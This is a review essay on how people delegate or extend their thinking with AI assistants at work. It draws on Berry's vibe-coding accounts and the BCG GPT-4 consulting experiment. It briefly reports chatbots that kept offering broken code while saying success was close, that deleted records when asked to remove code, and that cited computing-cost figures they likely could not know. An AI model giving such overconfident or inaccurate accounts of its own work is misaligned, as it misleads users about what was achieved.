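# Delegating Thought or Extending It: How People Use AI Assistants at Work, and How That Changes with Use

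## Delegating thought and extending it: definitions and tests

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them using a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are among the best known. People at work use them to draft documents, find information, analyse figures and write code. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) review the research on such use in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. In one representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and writing was the main use in work messages.

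Two colleagues can use the same assistant for the same job and do very different amounts of the thinking. One hands part of the thinking over, while the other gets more done but still decides what the problem is and whether the answer is any good. Researchers usually call the first delegation and the second augmentation, but they draw the line between the two in different places. Neither is good or bad in itself. Few people regret leaving long division to a calculator, and plenty of office work doesn't need more thought than it already gets.

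### Offloading, delegation and augmentation

The broadest term is cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that reduces a task's mental demands by changing the information processing it requires. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Using a shopping list or a chatbot also fits the definition. The definition does not specify what kind of mental work the person sheds or whether they lose anything by doing so.

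Cognitive delegation is narrower and means handing an AI a step of thinking (framing the question, reasoning towards an answer, or judging the answer) and no longer doing that step oneself. Berry (2025) describes it in *AI Sprints* as offloading interpretive judgement, and sets it beside two other modes of working with a chatbot, productive augmentation and cognitive overhead. Augmentation means using an AI to achieve more than one could alone while still doing the framing and judging oneself.

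Delegation comes in degrees, because people hand over individual steps and rarely a whole job. *Doom Researching* (2026) gives a scale for academic work. A researcher who has an AI convert a unit or find a reference keeps the intellectual judgement. A researcher who has it summarise the literature instead of reading it has let the AI replace one intellectual operation. At the far end of the scale, the researcher asks the AI which questions matter and what to conclude.

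Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, distinguish kinds of delegation by what the delegated step does for the person. They use "outsourcing" for handing over peripheral, routine work such as retrieval or formatting, and "offloading" for handing over the reasoning that builds understanding, such as drafting an argument or constructing an explanation. They regard outsourcing as generally unproblematic but offloading as a threat to durable understanding. Their argument rests on cognitive load theory, in which working memory is very limited and people learn by making an effort to fit new material into what they already know. Handing over the formatting frees working memory for that effort, whereas handing over the explanation removes the effort. Their "offloading" is much narrower than Risko and Gilbert's and close to cognitive delegation.

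Research on earlier tools partly supports this distinction. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Kuhn and colleagues would expect this result, since a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to set up the problem. The findings on satellite navigation fit their distinction less well. Habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years, even though finding one's way also seems like a routine task. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether generative AI will have effects similar to the calculator's. They point out that earlier tools stored and calculated, while generative AI also composes.

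The distinction also depends on the person's purpose. A step is peripheral only relative to what someone has already mastered or is trying to learn, and a person writing the weekly sales report may not be trying to learn anything. Kuhn and colleagues still extend their argument to professional work, because they see people's capacity to generate and evaluate claims themselves as being at stake.

### What economists mean by augmentation

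Economists used the word "augmentation" first, for a different question, which is how a tool affects a worker's tasks, output and pay. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls a technology labour-augmenting if it makes workers more effective at the tasks they already do, and automating if machines or algorithms take over tasks that workers used to perform. Replacing an electrician's hand wire-stripper with an electric one augments labour, while using a robot to install the cable automates it. The paper adds capital-augmenting technologies (a lighter, faster stripper), technologies that create new tasks (fibre optics, which required new expertise) and "expertise-leveling" technologies, which let less expert workers do what only others could do before. Of the five, only the creation of new tasks counts as unambiguously good for workers, and most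 real tools fit several categories.

Whether a tool automates or augments labour does not determine who does the thinking. Acemoglu and colleagues class the word processor as an automation technology, yet screenwriters welcomed it because it saved labour and left them to invent the story. They delegated no significant thinking to it. Now suppose an assistant lets an analyst finish three reports a day instead of one. An economist could fairly say that the tool augments her labour, but the output figures would be the same whether she thought hard about all three reports or read none of them.

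Sometimes the two readings agree. One of the paper's hypothetical tools directs an untrained person step by step through an aircraft inspection, while another suggests tests to a trained technician, who decides what to do. With the first tool, the person still does the manual work, but the machine makes the diagnosis. Wages fall as well, because airlines pay technicians for diagnosis. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, adds to the confusion by using the terms in another way. It sorts conversations into automated and augmentative by the form of the exchange, which answers neither the economist's question nor the cognitive one.

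### Four tests

The literature offers at least four ways to tell whether a person delegated their thinking to an AI assistant or used it to extend their thinking. One can ask which steps the person and the assistant each performed, who made the decisions, who formed a view first, and whether the person could defend or redo the work without help.

The most direct test is to list the steps of a task and see who performed each one. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) did this for 638 real conversations between people and AI systems on five platforms, about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The researchers' software splits each message into small actions and labels them as shaping if they propose a goal, idea or requirement, and as executing if they carry something out. The models did 96 to 99% of the executing. If delegation depends on who performs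 the steps, almost everyone in the sample was delegating almost everything, and the test hardly separates one user from another.

The results look different when the question is who makes the decisions. Planning decisions settle what to do and what counts as done, while execution decisions settle how to do it. Studies of coding agents also use this division. In the same conversations, people supplied between 75 and 89% of the shaping, but the models' share grew as the goals became more specific. The most specific level is the single requirement, the smallest condition that can be checked separately, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. The models introduced 33% of these requirements in academic writing and 47% in data analysis. Users set the overall goals, but the AI supplied many of the details, which can determine the result of a technical task.

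Kim and colleagues also looked at logs of people working with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps between a person's instructions. The agents introduced only about 5% of the requirements in academic writing and 6% in data analysis. An agent may do more of the work than a chatbot while making a smaller share of the decisions. The two sets of logs came from different users and settings, so autonomy may not be the cause of the gap, but the figures do show that an AI system can carry out many steps while making few of the decisions.

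It can also be hard to tell whether the user or the assistant made a decision. Kim and colleagues hand-sorted a small sample of cases in which an assistant had indirectly influenced a requirement that the user stated. In 60% of them, the user had seen a draft or other product and realised what else they wanted. Asking people what they decided is not a reliable test either. When ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Ten people is very few, but a shift of that size makes it unlikely that users keep track reliably.

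It matters whether a person forms a view before seeing the AI's answer, because judging an answer is a different mental task from producing one. As Kuhn and colleagues put it, someone who reads a fluent explanation only has to assess whether it seems correct, since the structure is already there. Someone who has already formed a view can also compare the explanation with that view. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which students had to generate ideas before consulting a language model. These students did no better at the time but gained the most on a later task without AI. In practice, the test is weak because a person can form a view without leaving any record of it, or form one and then not use it.

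The remaining test looks past the conversation to the person. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a graduate student who has an AI draft the argument of a review article, polishes the phrasing and submits a text that reads well. Asked later to defend the core argument, she struggles, because the reasoning was never hers. Defending and redoing are separate abilities, and the literature has put more effort into measuring the ability to redo, or unassisted performance: how well a person does the task when the AI is not available. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodic "AI-off" assessments and a drift rate computed from them:

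drift rate = (unaided score at the later date − unaided score at the earlier date) ÷ time between them

By Di Santi and Florida's definition, an analyst who scores 80 unaided in January and 74 in July is delegating, because her drift rate is −1 point a month. A drift rate of zero or above is compatible with what they call amplification, but amplification also requires the person and AI together to score higher than either does alone. If the analyst scores 60 alone, the AI 80 and the two together 80, she does better than she could alone, but the pair does no better than the AI. The gain index, which is the joint score minus the better solo score, divided by the better solo score, is then zero. With a joint score of 84, it would be 0.05. This standard is stricter than the usual notion of augmentation, and it rises with every improvement in the AI. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures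 only in a computer simulation.

### A memo on competitors' prices

The tests can give very different results for the same case. In an invented example, a firm that sells office printers wants a memo on its competitors' prices and on whether to change its own.

The expert has priced printers for ten years. In one instruction to the assistant, she names four rivals, attaches their price sheets and asks for the discounted prices that large customers pay, excluding service contracts. She also asks whether the price of her firm's mid-range model is out of line. The assistant extracts the figures, makes them comparable, drafts a page and recommends a 5% cut. She checks the figures against the sheets, corrects one, finds the recommendation sensible and sends the memo.

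The novice joined last month. He tells the assistant that he thinks the firm's printers are too expensive and asks how to write such a memo. Over thirteen messages, the assistant proposes which rivals to include, suggests comparing list prices, supplies the headings and concludes that the firm's prices are in line with the market. He looks up the prices on the rivals' websites, fills in the table and types the text himself. He accepts every suggestion, including the conclusion, which contradicts his opening remark.

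| Test | Expert, one message | Novice, thirteen messages |
|---|---|---|
| Who performed the steps | Delegation: the AI extracted, calculated and drafted | Largely augmentation: he gathered the prices, filled the table and typed the text |
| Who made the decisions | Augmentation: she chose the rivals, the kind of price and the question | Delegation: the AI proposed all of these and he agreed |
| Who formed a view first | Mixed: she framed the question, but read the recommendation before she had one of her own | Augmentation: he began with an opinion |
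| Can the person defend or redo it | Augmentation: she can explain every choice and could redo the memo in a day | Delegation: he can repeat the memo's reasons but cannot say why it uses list prices |

The number of messages is a poor guide to whether someone is delegating thought or extending it. Someone judging only by the form of the exchange would probably classify the expert's single instruction as automation and the novice's long conversation as augmentation. Kim and colleagues open their paper with a similar example of two students. One types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed its thesis over twenty turns. The other dictates each goal and constraint across a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist.

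Cognitive delegation concerns framing, reasoning and judging, so the decisions and the ability to defend them should count for more here than the typing. On that reading, the novice delegated nearly everything, even though he began with an opinion, because he never compared the assistant's conclusion with it. Adopting an AI's answer without forming or consulting one's own judgement is called cognitive surrender, and the novice's case shows that it can happen to someone who thought first.

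The expert is a less clear example than she seems, because she handed over some reasoning and recovered only part of it through verification, which means checking an AI's output against evidence or one's own reasoning before using it. She verified the data by comparing the figures with the price sheets. She found the 5% cut sensible but did not work through whether it followed from the data. The line between outsourcing and offloading is also different for the two of them, because she has drafted dozens of such memos and learns little from another, while he would have learned what a comparable price is by having to choose one.

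### The extended-mind objection

The argument so far rests on the assumption that whatever happens in the assistant happens outside the person's own thinking. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) reject that assumption in *The Extended Mind*. They argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking without hesitation had it happened inside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including choosing the button, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would count that as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

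Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, as other people would consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They find the case convincing because Otto consults the notebook constantly, can access the information easily, automatically endorses it when he retrieves it, and wrote it there because he had consciously endorsed it in the past. They doubt whether this last feature is strictly necessary.

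Applied to office work, the argument implies that when a worker always has a dependable assistant at hand, a step of thinking she passes to it moves to another part of the system that does her thinking, so she has not given it away. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources, and that people should see the threats and promises of AI in that light.

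The objection weakens one of the tests, the AI-off assessment. Clark and Chalmers expect competence to drop when a person loses the external part, just as it would if they lost part of the brain. They would therefore predict a poor score for a well-extended mind, so a poor score alone cannot show that the person had stopped thinking.

Margondai and colleagues object that a language model used well fails the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but language models can be confidently wrong, so a careful user does check them. The model is then "consulted, not extended". This has an awkward result in the memo example, where the novice, who accepted everything, resembles Otto on this condition and the expert does not. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting, though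 they allowed that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs. But if trust and reliance are what make a tool part of the mind, a tool can extend a person's thinking and still make it worse.

The person also needs to be able to judge what the tool returns. Even writers sympathetic to the extended mind ask for something similar. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) holds that using an external resource is not enough to make it part of an extended cognitive system. According to *Doom Researching*, Clark himself calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep outside resources from degrading the thinking they become part of. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes how users could lose the ability to judge without noticing. An explanation is always on the screen, so they still feel that they understand,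 but its sources are hidden or missing, so they can no longer audit it.

The version of the reply that rests on error weakens as models improve, since hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator. Kuhn and colleagues' version does not depend on error rates. They argue that somebody must answer for whether a claim is warranted, and that an AI system cannot. Neither version requires the person to be able to redo the work. The expert can test a price table against the sheets in minutes, though compiling it would take her most of a day. The question is harder when people learned to judge the work by doing it, and whether they can still judge it after they stop doing it is an empirical matter. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that the user is often uniquely placed to supply evidence on whether a given use is extension, useful scaffolding or harmful dependency. However,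 the ten participants who misjudged their own contributions give us reason not to rely on the user's word alone. A manager will learn more by asking the novice why he chose list prices than by asking how much of the memo was his.

### Three timescales of drift

The division of thinking steps between a person and an AI assistant may also change with repeated use. This change, called drift, can be towards delegation or away from it. It can happen on three timescales, which need different evidence.

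The shortest timescale is a single task. A user may begin a conversation by setting out what they want and end it by approving whatever the assistant produces. Kim and colleagues found that models produced a growing share of the requirements as programming and data-analysis sessions went on, and eventually overtook users in data analysis. The models' share stayed much lower in writing and planning. The rise in technical work may not mean that users were delegating more of their thinking, since the later stages of a data analysis consist largely of technical detail, which users seldom specify at any stage.

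Over months, a person may consult the AI earlier and earlier in a task, until asking comes before thinking. Kuhn and colleagues call this "delegation drift" and distinguish it from the division of work within an episode. They offer it as a hypothesis. The experiment they cite for it used a predictive decision aid, not a chatbot, and it also contains evidence against drift, because participants who happened to see the aid make an early mistake relied on it much less afterwards. The drift rate that Di Santi and Florida propose tracks unaided skill, which can change separately from habits. An analyst could hand over more each month and keep her skill through other work, or hand over a constant share and slowly lose it.

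Over the longest timescale, both the population of users and the products change. Suppose that 1,000 people use an assistant in January and hand over the reasoning in 30% of their tasks. By July another 1,000 people have joined, who hand it over in 50% of theirs. The average has risen to 40%, although no one has changed their behaviour. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from a different mix of users or tasks. It can look like drift, as it does here, but it can also hide drift. If the original users had moved from 30% to 40% while the newcomers stood at 20%, the average would have stayed at 30%. A new release can also shift everyone at once. When a chatbot gains the ability to work through a folder of files by itself, people hand over more steps the next day because the product has changed, not because they have formed a habit over time.

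Comparing users by tenure, or how long they have used a product, only partly solves the problem. Early users differ from those who signed up later, and people who disliked the product have left. To find out whether individuals drift in how they use it, researchers have to follow the same people over time and record which version of the product they were using.

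## One researcher's account of coding with a chatbot

Drift within a single task is easiest to follow when someone records their requests and the chatbot's replies. David Berry, a humanities scholar at the University of Sussex, did this in October 2025 after building a small program with Google's Gemini. By his own account, he had handed over a judgement without deciding to. *Co-Writing with an LLM* (Berry, 2025) quotes many of his requests word for word. He then used the episode in *AI Sprints* to make a general argument about research with chatbots.

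### The practice-test program

Berry's son was preparing for the Thinking Skills Assessment, an Oxford admissions test that opens with 50 multiple-choice questions. Oxford publishes past papers as PDF files with the answers in a separate file, so students mark their own work by hand. Berry wanted a web page that would show the questions, time the student and mark the answers. He built it with 67 prompts over two days by "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in early 2025 for describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it, often without reading the code.

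Berry first asked for a program that would take the questions out of the PDFs and present them one at a time. Questions 1 to 20 came through correctly, but somewhere between questions 30 and 40 the program stopped with an error, because the layout of the PDF was less regular than he had assumed. He pasted the error message, which showed a count of 31 questions instead of 50, into the chat and asked for more robust error handling. Gemini wrote more elaborate rules for finding the questions in the text, and made them more elaborate again when he refined the request. Even when a version got through the whole file, it shortened or garbled some of the wording, which can ruin a reasoning question.

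The plan failed because many of the questions contain diagrams or tables that text extraction loses, and better rules could not have fixed that. Berry admits that he should have seen this from the start. Gemini kept producing new versions without warning him that the approach was flawed. Eventually he typed "ok this isn't working" and asked for a different design, which worked. It showed the original PDF on one side of the screen and buttons for the answers on the other, and used extraction only for the answer sheet, which is a plain list of numbers and letters.

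Berry says he trusted Gemini with a complicated document because it had succeeded with simpler requests, and that its readiness to try again encouraged him to persist. The prompts he prints support only part of this. The first is the difficult request, so the simple successes must have come from earlier work he does not describe, or from the first 20 questions. Those questions might have been enough to encourage him, because a program that reads 20 questions out of 50 looks nearly finished, and each repair seems to need only a little more work.

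Berry does not say how many of the 67 prompts went into the failed approach. He probably lost little time on it, since the whole project took about four hours, or less than four minutes a prompt. When an attempt is that quick, trying again can be reasonable, and several failed fixes in a row do not prove that a user has stopped thinking. But Berry neglected the larger question of whether text extraction could ever preserve the papers, and no single failure forced him to ask it.

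### Delegation, augmentation and overhead

Berry divides the project into three modes. He classes the failed extraction as cognitive delegation and the second attempt as productive augmentation, because he realized that extraction had to be abandoned and proposed the display, while Gemini quickly wrote an interface that would have taken him far longer.

The third mode, cognitive overhead, appeared as the program grew towards 1,000 lines. Gemini mixed up versions, brought back features that Berry had rejected and undid recent changes. He began using version numbers and adding instructions such as "fix only this". Supervising the model used up part of the effort he had saved by not writing code. But overhead is more a burden than a mode, and it can accompany either of the other two.

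The delegation in this case is also unusual. Berry set the goal, chose the extraction approach, tried out the versions and noticed the garbled wording, so he does well on the test of who made the decisions, even in the failed phase. But for a while neither he nor Gemini judged whether the approach was sound. If he had delegated that judgment to a competent programmer, somebody would have been considering it.

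### The competence effect

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966, matched simple patterns in what people typed and returned scripted replies in the manner of a therapist. Users credited it with insight and emotional intelligence, which later writers called the ELIZA effect. To believe in ELIZA, people had to overlook its obvious repetitions. Berry thinks current chatbots mislead people through what he calls the competence effect, which is harder to resist because the evidence seems to justify their trust. The code runs, the chatbot fixes bugs when asked, and it appears to learn from corrections.

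His two essays describe it differently. In the first, people see output that works and infer an understanding that the model lacks. In *AI Sprints*, the model's over-confidence hides the fact that it cannot do the task. The first version needs successes and implies that trust grows as they accumulate, while the second can happen even when everything is failing, because it depends on the model's tone. Berry's story has some of both, with 20 good questions followed by broken code that Gemini cheerfully recommended. Neither version requires settling whether language models understand anything, since people who overestimate a tool will misuse it either way.

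The essay that introduced the term may contain a small example of the effect. Berry repeats Gemini's calculation that it had used three minutes of computing, costing about $0.20. He compares this time with his own four hours and calls the ratio a staggering productivity multiplier. A chatbot does not normally have access to such figures, and he does not mention checking them.

Berry was still susceptible to the effect later, even though he had a name for it by then. *Vibe Decoding* (Berry, 2026) describes how he built a much larger web application for annotating historical source code, this time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. He counts most of the work as productive augmentation, but then he tried to turn the application into a desktop program. Claude would fix one part and break another, then fix the second and bring back the first fault, while repeatedly telling him that success was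 close. He felt that it might work if he managed the project a little better. He gave up after three stages of implementation, and he calls the episode a clear example of the competence effect.

### Borrowed themes in interview transcripts

Berry thinks the same slide is harder to notice in research than in programming. In his example, a researcher has a model sort interview transcripts about precarious work into themes, and it might return "job insecurity", "financial stress", "wellbeing" and "work-life balance". These labels sound right because they match common-sense ideas about work. Berry suspects they come from the management consultancy documents and self-help books in the model's training data. They leave out who has the power to impose insecure contracts and who gains from them, which a critical sociologist would ask about.

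Suppose an interviewee says that she accepts every shift because the agency stops calling people who refuse. A researcher could accurately label this "job insecurity", which describes her worry, or "employer control of hours", which describes what the agency does. A researcher who uses the first because it was on the model's list has adopted one way of explaining precarious work without noticing that there was a choice.

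According to Berry, buggy code fails visibly, whereas a poor analysis can still look plausible. In his own project, however, versions of the code that ran without an error still produced garbled wording. He could recognise this fault, and notice that questions were missing, because he had the original paper to check against and knew there should be 50 questions. Thematic coding has no equivalent reference, since two competent sociologists can draw different themes from the same transcripts. A theme that the researcher would not have chosen is therefore not recognisable as a mistake. An outsider reading the finished article could not easily tell whether the author had chosen the framework or taken it from the model.

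The example is hypothetical. It does not appear in an earlier version of the essay that Berry published in November 2025, so he probably added it to illustrate the argument rather than to report something he had observed.

### Berry's working practices

Berry proposes the AI sprint, a short, intensive research session in which one person works closely with a model. He recommends one to five days because Gemini had struggled with a program of only about 1,000 lines. That limit soon looked too strict, as the annotation project he began in January 2026 ran for 18 days and reached 15,116 lines, though with a different model and in a tool designed for long coding projects.

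Berry's most useful recommendation is to have the model produce intermediate objects, such as summary tables or coded excerpts, that the researcher can inspect before drawing a conclusion. For the transcripts, this could be a table that sets each quotation beside its label. The researcher would see the remark about shifts under "job insecurity" and could object. For the test program, a printout of the extracted questions beside the original pages would have revealed the lost diagrams on the first day. Berry warns that people can mistake these objects for plain facts when they are products of the processing. A table of quotations also shows only what the model selected, so the researcher has to go back to the transcripts to find what it left out.

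Berry also suggests that researchers writing prompts name their theoretical framework before asking for any processing, request several alternative sets of themes, ask what criteria the model used, and treat everything it returns as provisional. Naming the framework first is the most direct protection, because it leaves the framing to the researcher. Asking for criteria is weaker, because the model can write a fluent answer that doesn't describe how it arrived at the labels.

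Berry also wants researchers to keep working with human colleagues, because someone working alone with a chatbot encounters no real disagreement. In the annotation project, a colleague asked whether algorithmic help was compatible with critical reflection at all, and within hours Berry added a switch to turn the AI off.

None of these practices helps a user decide when to abandon an approach, which was the difficulty in both projects. A time limit on the whole sprint limits how much time is lost but doesn't identify which part of the work is hopeless. Berry's advice to document failures was also hard to follow. When he told Claude to remove the desktop version, it deleted the records along with the code and left little more than a short note that the attempt had failed. He has not compared working with and without these practices.

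### Evidence beyond the single case

Berry is describing his own experience, and he says the theory occurred to him only afterwards, as he reflected on a practical project. People writing in hindsight tend to divide events into neater phases than there were at the time. Programmers also persisted with approaches that wouldn't work long before chatbots existed, and a single case is not enough to establish that Gemini made Berry persist longer than he would have on his own.

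Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trust carries over from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports on 240 people who did three unrelated tasks with the same simulated assistant. By design, the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, and people with higher estimates delegated more.

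The paper treats any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because how an assistant does on one task is some evidence about how it will do on another. The participants' slow learning is more relevant to Berry's case. They revised their estimates by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80 to 70, a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 75. A user who updates like this will put up with several failures before giving up. But the participants made one-off choices with immediate feedback, whereas Berry was in a long exchange with a model that kept offering him another version.

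People rely less on an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it on a task worth $0.50. Those who had seen one failure bid $0.27 on average, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. That drop is small for a fivefold increase in errors, but even the higher bid was cautious for a tool that had succeeded nine times out of ten, so these participants were not over-trusting it.

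Berry may also have made this mistake because he judged the request by how hard it would be for a person. Copying out 50 questions is tedious but easy. In experiments described in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people predicting how ChatGPT would do on maths problems relied heavily on how hard the problems were for humans, even though this was unrelated to ChatGPT's performance. Better models do not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because people extrapolate from successes in ways that don't match the models' abilities.

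It is much less clear how often coding sessions go the way Berry's did. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*. Of the 96 that discuss how sessions unfold, 49 describe repeated cycles of prompting and patching that never converge. So the pattern is familiar, but 49 is a count of sources, not sessions. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) classed 64% of 132 experiences from practitioners' own accounts as instant success and flow, 13% as a struggle with prompts and 11% as breakdown or abandonment. People choose what to write about, so these shares may be far from the true ones.

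Berry's lack of professional training may not explain much. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people with different levels of programming experience, and all groups reported a similar, moderate tendency to abandon tasks when the AI's code became too messy. But abandoning a task can show good judgement, and a loop of failed fixes is not necessarily delegation, since a programmer can doubt the approach throughout.

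## Consultants solving a business case with GPT-4

Berry had only his own prompts to review. In May and June 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, logged what hundreds of its consultants typed into a chatbot while they worked on invented assignments. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Later models have long surpassed it, so the gains and losses that researchers measured are out of date. The logs are still useful because they show how people with the same task and tool divided the thinking between themselves and the model.

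### The experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* first appeared as a working paper (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), and a journal later published a revised version (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants without management roles. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. Honest effort counted towards the annual bonus, and BCG told supervisors which participants had come in the top 20%.

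About half of the consultants, 385, developed a new shoe. They answered up to 18 questions, from listing ten ideas for an underserved market to writing a press release. In pretests, GPT-4 had done this sort of work well from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the questions and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher. The working paper, which used two graders per answer rather than the journal version's three, reported a quality gain of around 40%. The gain also depends on what the graders look at. It was only 12 to 14% when design students with footwear experience scored each idea from the first question for creativity.

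The other 373 consultants worked on a business case that the researchers and BCG designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. A fictional clothing company called Kleding has separate brands for men, women and children, and its chief executive wants to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes of interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words that named a brand and suggested what to do with it. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. Even when a user pasted in all the material, GPT-4 tended to miss this and recommend the wrong brand.

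Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with only GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant, but the training did not help. The trained consultants were the quickest, taking 26 minutes on average, compared with 31 for those with only GPT-4 and 38 for those without AI.

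Graders who did not know the right answer then scored how coherent and persuasive the memos were. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 18 to 25% higher than those without it, and they still scored higher among memos that recommended the wrong brand. GPT-4 was good at the writing and bad at the analysis on the same assignment, so readers could not tell from the quality of the prose whether the advice was sound.

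Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that one case is a narrow basis for conclusions, and that a new model can make AI capable of any given task. They designed the case to make GPT-4 fail, so the average loss of 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often AI misled consultants in their ordinary work, even in 2023. But the consultants were skilled, had something to gain from being right, and didn't have to use the chatbot's answer. Many still accepted a recommendation they would probably have avoided on their own, much as people do in experiments with reasoning tests.

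### Three ways of working

The working paper had already described two ways of using GPT-4 among the consultants who got the Kleding case right. Centaurs, named after the half-human, half-horse creature, gave some parts of the work to GPT-4 and did the rest themselves. Cyborgs mixed their own work with the model's throughout, sometimes starting a sentence for it to finish. A later working paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025), extended the analysis to the consultants who got the case wrong and added a third group, the Self-Automators. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) is an account of this work by four of the same researchers.

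The analysis covers nearly 5,000 exchanges by 244 consultants, or about 20 each. These are evtently all the consultants who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case, since the two groups with access had 119 and 125 members. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that BCG's platform recorded and time-stamped every exchange and that the consultants also gave follow-up interviews. The researchers classified each consultant by who chose what to do and who worked out how to do it. This resembles the division between planning and execution decisions, but the chief executive's request had already set the overall goal, so "what" here means the choice of steps on the way to the memo.

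| Way of working | Share of consultants | Who chose the steps | Who chose how to do them | Skills the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | The consultant | Largely GPT-4 | New skill in working with AI, with subject expertise maintained |
| Centaur | 14% | The consultant | The consultant | Deeper subject expertise, but little new skill with AI |
| Self-Automator | 27% | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Neither |

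The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. None of the consultants decided for themselves how to carry out steps that GPT-4 had chosen.

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes Self-Automators as consultants who copied all the data into a single prompt and had their memo after one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

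Centaurs used GPT-4 more for reference and copy editing. One asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then used the formula in Excel. Others asked for general information about the industry, or wrote their own text and had GPT-4 improve it. Some told the researchers they felt uneasy about taking credit for work an AI had produced, and Walsh reports that they were partly trying to avoid relying on it too much.

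Cyborgs used GPT-4 at every stage. The following invented session combines the habits that the researchers list. A consultant tells GPT-4 to act as a retail strategist and compare the growth of the three brands. She objects that one of the interviews contradicts the result, pastes in more figures and has it redo the comparison. Then she asks it to check its work, requests a draft of the memo and goes through the draft with GPT-4 paragraph by paragraph.

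Centaurs recommended the right brand most often, and both Centaurs and Cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than Self-Automators. Candelon and colleagues rank the groups by accuracy without giving percentages, but about 159 of the 244 consultants (65%) were right overall. Even if all of the roughly 34 Centaurs were right, only about 60% of the Cyborgs and Self-Automators combined were, far below the rate for consultants who had no AI. The ranking also doesn't show whether the Centaurs did better than consultants without AI or only avoided most of the harm from using it.

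The classification records who chose the steps and methods but not who judged the result, which is where cognitive delegation matters most. A Cyborg could direct every step of the analysis and still let GPT-4 choose which brand to back. Conversely, a consultant might read the interviews closely, choose a brand herself and then use one long prompt to have GPT-4 write up the memo. Her log would look much like a Self-Automator's, just as the printer expert's single instruction looks like automation. The follow-up interviews may have revealed some of these cases, though people don't reliably report their own contribution.

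Each consultant also gets one label for the whole task, although some of them probably changed their approach partway through, as Berry did.

### What the consultants may have learned

The researchers say the Cyborgs gained "newskilling", the Centaurs "upskilling" and the Self-Automators "no skilling". This is plausible, since people practise something when they look up a formula and apply it, or try six ways of phrasing a request, but very little when they paste in the files and submit the reply.

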